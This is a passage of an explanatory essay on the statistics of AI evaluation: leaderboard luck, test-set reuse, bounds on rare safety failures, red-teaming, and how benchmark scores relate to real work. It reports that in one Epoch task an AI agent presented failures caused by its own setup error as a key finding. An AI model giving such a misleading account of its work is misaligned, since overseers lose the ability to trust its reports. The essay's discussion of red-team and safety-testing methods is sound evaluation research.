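Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalised linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form it resembles the Rasch model, but it treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, so evaluators can use it to estimate generalised accuracy.

In tests on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, the mixed model gave about the same accuracies as plain averages but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, though an evaluator can check some of these against the data.

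On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for models and people, or the labels were inaccurate to begin with.

The mixed model also separates B from W. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. One task asks about small tables of data on penguins, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Some penguin questions were much harder than others, while the logic questions were more alike in difficulty. The models' results on each question were more consistent across attempts on the penguin task. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the penguin score,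 which needs more questions.

No statistical model of the tasks accounts for an error that affects all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding tasks doesn't reduce a judge model's bias towards one system. Adding tasks also doesn't undo the effect of a tight memory limit.

### The luck of the winner

These intervals apply to a model that the evaluator chose before seeing its score. A leaderboard draws attention to the top-scoring model, whose score was probably helped by luck, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. If ten models each had a generalised accuracy of 80% and took separate tests of 500 tasks, the best score would average almost 83%. If they took the same test and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would still average about 82%.

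In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the winner's score on public leaderboards. They drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the models again on each sample. They then measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded the same model's score on the full set, and scaled the average excess to the full set's size.

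On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is inflated by 0.9 points, for an adjusted score of 78.3%. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order cannot be determined from the tasks.

The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven gains could still be real. Luck had also inflated the previous record, so some of the inflation cancels when one record replaces another. But most of these records are weak evidence that the new system was better. The median gain was 0.8 points, less than half the standard error that Wang's rule gives for a gap between two entries.

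Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The method assumes that tasks are independent, though the adjustment for SWE-bench changed little under other assumptions. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it does not remove points that a model gained by remembering solutions.

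Selection can do more harm when most of the candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses loops that propose changes to an AI system and keep those that raise its score. A change that lowers the true pass rate by 1 point, tested with a standard error of 1 point, will appear to help about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about 0.5 points.

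### Private tries on a public leaderboard

A developer can also select a lucky score before anyone else sees the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of tasks, since its users write the prompts, but picking the best of several noisy scores has the same effect there.

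They then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck may not explain all of that gap, because one version may really have been better.

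The same ambiguity applies to Meta's 27 versions. Testing many versions is a sensible way to find a good one, and only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing many versions, but they give it as about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the live experiment is better evidence. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

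### Tuning to the test set

The discussion so far assumes that developers use the scores only to choose among finished models. If they also use the scores to decide what to build next, the test set can influence the design itself, and the error can grow much larger.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a test set to make choices can inflate the score on it. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled every example at random, and set aside half of the examples as a test set, or *holdout*. An imaginary analyst looked for attributes that were correlated with the label in the training half and kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout. The 500 strongest then voted on each label. Because the labels were random, no method could average better than 50% on new examples,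 but the measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. Each chosen attribute matched the holdout labels slightly by chance, and the vote combined these small matches. A developer who keeps every prompt change that raises the score on the same 500 tasks takes a similar risk.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, *Thresholdout*, is a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout and compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget of such answers. Because each answer reveals so little, the analyst can ask a very large number of questions before the holdout becomes unreliable. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

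The method is hard to apply to today's leaderboards. It needs training data from the same source as the test, which most evaluation sets for language models lack, and a holdout that developers can't see. The experiment also used a threshold of 4 points, which would hide most of the differences that leaderboards show.

Developers have reused test sets for decades, with better results than the theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, on which models scored 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller picture benchmark. They considered three explanations for the drop: chance in drawing the new pictures, adaptation of the models to the old ones, and a difference between the two populations of pictures. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could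 account for only about 1 point.

Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If developers had been adapting to the old pictures, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new pictures than on the old ones, since their developers had more years of feedback. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely cause of the lower scores.

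*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites similar evidence from an analysis of classification contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, which found no significant overfitting of this kind. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the protection to similarity between the models. A new model that gets mostly the same pictures right as the old ones has few new chances to score higher by luck.

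This history is only partly reassuring for language models, because their evaluation sets are often much smaller. In the worst case that *The Benchmark Lottery* describes, the false gain after i rounds of feedback on N tasks grows like √(i/N). ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the same number of rounds could produce ten times the error on SWE-bench Verified. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that developers still tune their models on the same public questions they report scores on, because organisers often withhold the official test labels.

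### What the tasks are a sample of

Miller's formulas are based on the assumption that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Almost nobody builds evaluation sets that way. The people who build them take the tasks they can find, drop those they can't grade, and often select for difficulty, as Kelly and colleagues did.

Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave the same kind of workers the same instructions. They still found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original population, which nobody had precisely defined. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original pictures. A small choice about which pictures to keep moved the score by more than ten times the 1-point statistical margin.

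For a hand-collected set, the margin of 3.5 points therefore estimates only how much the score would have varied if the same collectors, following the same procedure, had found a different 500 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, those would be other accepted, testable repairs to the same dozen projects. The margin doesn't cover any difference between the model's pass rate on such repairs and its pass rate on a company's private code, and the 500 results alone aren't enough to estimate that difference.

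Some evaluators don't need to generalize to a wider population of questions. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. Benchmark accuracy is then the right target, and enough repeated runs can measure it to any desired precision. NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider population, but recommends that they state their choice.

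A company that tests models on its own bugs can satisfy the random-sample assumption by drawing tasks at random from its bug tracker. With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. That is wider than the margin for SWE-bench Verified, but it applies to the work the company wants done.

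## What zero observed failures says about rare failures

If a model passes all 1,000 tasks in a safety test, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 1,000) = 0. The real margin of error can't be zero, because a model that fails on average once in every 5,000 attempts would also pass all 1,000 tasks about 82% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability f, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

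(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

f ≈ 3 / n.

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, which is close when f is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 1,000 trials, it gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, so a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

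If people use the model ten million times a day in ways that resemble the test, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million trials without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench has 520 adversarial prompts, so a perfect score on it leaves open a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model that fails 1% of the time would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time, but one that fails 0.1% of the time would get it 59% of the time. Such tests are therefore good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones, and Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

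Mechanical and electrical engineers also use zero-failure tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers might calibrate a system to pass, which would make the trials a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The bound also requires exactly zero failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits AI developers' published results, points out that a reported "0%" doesn't establish this. Four failures in 1,000 trials also round to 0%, but the upper bound is then 0.9%. Some developers in the audit give the model as many as 30 attempts at a task and count the task once, so the number of tasks can't simply be used as n.

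Repeated attempts at one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts, and a few attempts provide little evidence even about that prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three attempts. By the exact formula, three passes on a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. Using prompts built from the same template causes a milder version of the same problem. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a within-group correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

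### Failures that the grader misses

A grader that detects only half of all failures reports them at a rate of f/2. The equation becomes (1 − f/2)^n = 0.05, and the bound doubles to 6/n, or 0.6% for 1,000 trials. This assumes the grader has an even chance of detecting any given failure. If it never detects one kind of failure, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Judge models also raise false alarms, so they rarely report exactly zero failures, even for a flawless model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a test for this situation. The evaluator sets a limit L on the failure rate and certifies the model only if the evidence rules out a rate of L or more. The procedure has four steps:

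1. The evaluator uses a small human-labelled calibration set to estimate d, the share of failures that the judge flags, and w, the share of sound responses that it wrongly flags.
2. The evaluator converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit: L′ = w + (d − w) · L.
3. The judge grades a much larger set of n responses.
4. The evaluator certifies the model if the judge's reported failure rate is below

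L′ − 1.645 · √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L² · d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − L)² · w(1 − w)/m₁ ],

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and sound responses that people labelled. The subtracted margin keeps the chance of certifying a model at or above the limit to about 5%. It grows when there are few human labels, so the test becomes stricter when the evaluator knows less about the judge.

Feng and colleagues' simulations use a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Suppose that 25 of the 100 labelled responses are failures, and that the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of sound responses. L′ is then 30% and the margin is 5 points, so a model is certified only if the judge flags at most 25% of its responses. A model with a true failure rate of about 19% has an even chance of certification. With the 100 human labels alone, that rate would be about 18%, so adding the 10,000 judge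 verdicts raises it by about 1 point. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 24%.

Feng and colleagues call this loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap". They also found it when they tested the method on real toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. The method kept wrongful certifications to about 5% and, with a good judge, certified acceptable models considerably more often than using human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better, but no practical method matched the version with known error rates.

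The method suits a limit of 25% much better than a limit of 0.1%. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of sound responses, the evaluator would need about 34,000 human-labelled sound responses to give a flawless model a 50% chance of certification at the 0.1% limit. This is because the judge's false alarms would be ten times as common as failures in a model that fails 0.1% of the time. Without the judge, people could certify the model by reading 3,000 responses and finding no failures. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

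For rare failures, a judge is more useful as a filter for human review. If it flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses and people find no real failures among them, its false alarms no longer matter. If the judge catches half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6/100,000, or 0.006%. The evaluator still has to estimate that share, for instance by planting known failures among the responses.

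### How much the answer depends on the prior

The rule of three gives an upper bound, but someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know what failure rate to expect. Bayesian statistics gives an answer by combining the test with the evaluator's earlier beliefs, the *prior*. A convenient prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, which treats those beliefs as if the evaluator had already seen a failures and b passes. After n further trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is

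a / (a + b + n).

The table shows what three evaluators would conclude from the same 1,000 passes.

| Prior | a | b | Expected failure rate | 95% upper limit | Expected failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (Laplace) | 1 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | ½ | ½ | 0.05% | 0.19% | 5,000 |
| About one failure in 100,000 | 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 99 |

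The first two priors are standard choices for someone who claims to know very little, yet one leads to a forecast of twice as many failures as the other. More passes lower both estimates but leave their ratio close to two. The third evaluator expected 100 failures in ten million uses before the test and expects 99 after it, so almost the whole estimate comes from the prior.

The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. In one of Kaur's examples, the model's failure rate is either 0.1%, which would be too high, or 0.05%, which would be acceptable. If both rates are equally likely at first, a perfect score on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same score lowers it to 7%.

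Kaur also calculates how large a test has to be if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. An evaluator who initially considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely needs 9,204 trials without a failure. By the same formula, one who starts out 90% confident in the lower rate needs about 4,800. Two regulators with the same standards could therefore disagree about whether 5,000 passes are enough, and they couldn't use the test results to determine who is right.

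### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Even when every response passes, some prompts come closer to a failure than others, and counting failures discards that information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures in a larger deployment. For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast of p for the worst prompt among 100,000.

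This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the tenth-worst of 1,000 prompts has a p of 10⁻⁵ and the worst has a p of 10⁻³. Going from the worst one in 100 prompts to the worst one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. If each further tenfold step does the same, the exponent will be −1.8 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1.08 for the worst of 100,000. The last is a probability of about 8%, although no prompt in the test had a probability above 0.1%.

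To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

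The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on sampled responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

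The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, and none in which the kind of prompt changed.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the method can fail even when the distribution stays the same. If one kind of attack makes up one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will reflect only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, with p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true probability was between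 5 and 246 times the forecast.

This was a harsher test than the original, because the forecasts used only 44 prompts and the factors come from whichever deployment size was worst for each model. The direction of the error also changed with sample size. With a similar score on one small model, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the sample were on average too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the chemical and biological tests, because doing so would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. Their replication therefore doesn't contradict the original accuracy figures for those topics, but those figures are a poor guide to how well the method works elsewhere.

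Other researchers have worked on the method's inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates p for a given prompt by steering a model towards harmful responses and correcting for the steering. This takes fewer sampled responses than waiting for harmful ones to appear without steering. More accurate values of p would make the points on the line more reliable, but wouldn't reveal kinds of prompt missing from the sample of prompts.

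### Random sampling and deliberate search

An evaluator can draw prompts at random from those that users send, or look for prompts that make the model fail. Random sampling gives a rate, but it misses very rare failures. OpenAI researchers replay a random sample of past conversations with a new model before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. (The chance is about 10%.)

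Searchers, often called *red teams*, can find such a failure in an afternoon if they know where to look. One reproducible example proves that the model can fail, no matter how many tests it has passed. It doesn't show how often users will meet the failure, because the searcher chose the prompt to cause it. Jones and colleagues point out that searchers can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

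OpenAI's figures for extremist content show how little a set of hard prompts can reveal about failure rates in real use. The company's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but their measured rates in real use were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

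A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found something in an unsafe model. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 passes in a row to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to have the fault, which developers almost never report doing.

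Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. Using n = 100 in the rule of three would be a mistake because the prompts are neither independent nor randomly sampled.

When people are trying to cause harm, how often a model fails on ordinary prompts can matter less than whether it can fail at all. Someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can reuse and publish it, so a failure that occurred once in ten million prompts may become common within days. The rate is usually more useful for accidental failures, where nobody is looking for such a prompt.

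Some methods search for failures and estimate how rare they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent one in 1,000 of the original distribution. If a fifth of the variations on those prompts then produce the target behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method can work with as few as 200 responses.

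Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long responses in twelve models and to repetitive responses in ten of those. The probabilities apply to prompts that the researchers generated from random points in another model's internal map of words, and the probabilities changed substantially with the choice of that model. The researchers therefore treat them as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

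## From test results to behaviour in use

If SWE-bench Verified had 50,000 tasks instead of 500, and every verdict were right, a pass rate of 80% would precisely measure how often a model fixes the kind of bug in the benchmark under the evaluation's conditions. A company that used the model could still be disappointed, because its work may differ from the tasks, its engineers may want more from a fix than passing tests, and the model may get more or less help than it had in the evaluation. The model may also behave differently in tests and in real use if it can tell them apart.

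### Where benchmark tasks come from

Few benchmarks use tasks that somebody wanted done. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with GPT-4o mini. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each.

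| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Sampled tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Scored answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

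Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concern contested ideas such as harmlessness, so a model could do well by one definition and badly by another. Researchers took all their tasks from readily available data in 12.3% of the articles, and some of their tasks in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a score on them would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

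The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review ends in 2024 and weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally. The 31.2% is also based on what researchers reported. Most of them did not compare their results with a realistic setting, so we don't know how those comparisons would have turned out.

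Some newer benchmarks are built from paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of projects that freelancers completed for clients on online platforms. People compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 passed 73% of SWE-bench Pro even after Cursor had blocked access to the published repairs. That pass rate is almost nine times its Remote Labor Index score, so it would have been a poor forecast of how the model performs on freelance work in general.

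Even freelance projects used as test tasks are tidier than most jobs. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, reviewers checked that each project came with complete instructions and materials. Real clients leave things out, and a good freelancer notices and asks. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, gives the model a simulated workplace for a banking analyst, consultant or lawyer and includes files unrelated to the task. This tests whether the model can find what it needs, but about 90% of the answers are plain text.

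### What maintainers would merge

The Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench differ in both their tasks and their standard of success, so comparing their scores can't show how much each difference matters. In March 2026, METR published a study that changed only the standard. METR took patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked people who maintain the software whether they would *merge* them (accept them into the project).

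METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. For each one, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a patch they could merge.

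Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had all merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the best rate anyone could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment (standard error 2.7). Together the two gaps imply that a little under 60% of the attempts passed the tests and a little under a quarter would have been merged, or about a third after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise.

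The adjustment is large given that it depends on 47 patches. METR's error figures leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which is about 13 points either way by the usual formula. The gap would shrink to about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and grow to about 30 with one of 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide, but a large gap remains in any of these cases.

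METR also tried a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human repairs reached that level. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue or had bugs, some because they broke other code, and some because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a false pass that better tests could catch. But better tests of behaviour would still pass a working patch in poor style, because it meets the benchmark's standard. The 24 points therefore combine grading errors with a difference between what the benchmark tests and what the maintainers want.

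The reasons patches fell short also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. So two models with similar pass rates can leave an engineer with very different amounts of cleanup.

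METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. Better instructions about a project's conventions might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

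The gap also showed some sign of widening. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to support a claim about the trend.

### One false fail in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, in which more than half of the 138 tasks examined had tests that could reject a valid patch.

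Both findings can be right. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and faulty tests are more common among those. It also asked whether a test could reject any valid repair, while METR asked whether the test had rejected a particular patch that a maintainer would merge. When an unfair test rejects a patch, METR's check does not count that as a false fail if the patch is wrong anyway, or if it fixes the bug but a maintainer would send it back for its style.

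Suppose 30% of failed patches come from tasks with unfair tests, half of those patches work, and maintainers would merge 40% of the working ones, close to the raw rate at which they accepted passing AI patches. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6% of failed patches would be false fails by METR's standard, or between one and two in 27. The sample is also small, so by the exact formula, one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

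METR's 3.7% figure is a reasonable check on METR's assumption, and correcting for it barely changed the results, but it is not good evidence that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are fair.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

METR held the tasks fixed, whereas Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do and judges the results as it would judge an employee's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of new studies. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

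Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would need 100% before it handed a task over, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended work that calls for judgement, such as designing an experiment. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A person would have to spot this mistake before the sound parts of the work were of any use.

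In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

A model that leads on the index may not be better at the work. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, 169 to 166, but about level with it on Epoch's tasks. The near tie may be due to chance, because 11 tasks with one attempt each are too few to reveal a small difference.

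Another explanation is that an index averages away differences that matter for particular jobs. Epoch also calculates separate indices by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, in an earlier version of the figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An employer who mainly needed programming done would have picked the wrong model by relying on the overall figure.

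Testing on realistic work also does not settle which model is better in general. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested the November models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. That ranking could mislead a firm that needs software written, as an overall index could.

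The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test set drops each task once models can do it, models will keep falling short on the remaining tasks, however much of the work they have taken over. The finding that no model met the standard is therefore true of the remaining tasks but understates how well models can do Epoch's work as a whole.

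A pass rate can depend more on how strictly the evaluator defines success than on which model is tested. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. A model can score that low even when most of its work is good. If it meets each of 20 criteria 85% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 4% of the time. The share of criteria met is the more useful measure for someone who can easily fix the last few faults, while the 3% matters more to anyone who wants to send the work out unread.

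### What scores do predict

The *predictive validity* of a test is how well its scores forecast something else the user cares about. Benchmarks have some predictive validity. Models' original ImageNet scores still predicted their order on the pictures that Recht and colleagues collected. Fable 5 leads both AA-Briefcase and the published results of the Remote Labor Index, which have different tasks and graders. METR also says its maintainer study is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

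Evidence about outcomes is scarcer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fable 5 also scores much higher on the Remote Labor Index (15.8% against 4.17%, though with a different scaffold), so in this case the model with the higher score also gave more useful help.

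Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot compared two models on one task, and that task had a clear numerical goal, as many benchmarks do. The pilot provides encouraging evidence about large differences between models and almost none about small ones.

An earlier METR study found that open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Even when benchmark scores correctly predict which of two models will help more, the level of those scores may not show whether either will save any time.

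There is also a statistical reason why scores predict broad progress better than they separate close rivals. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate strongly across several years of models. Among models of one generation the scores are close together, and the same amount of scatter hides more of the relationship. Psychologists call this *restriction of range*. If the correlation between scores and outcomes is r across all models, and the scores of the narrower group are spread only k times as widely, the correlation within that group is

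r · k / √(1 − r² + r² · k²),

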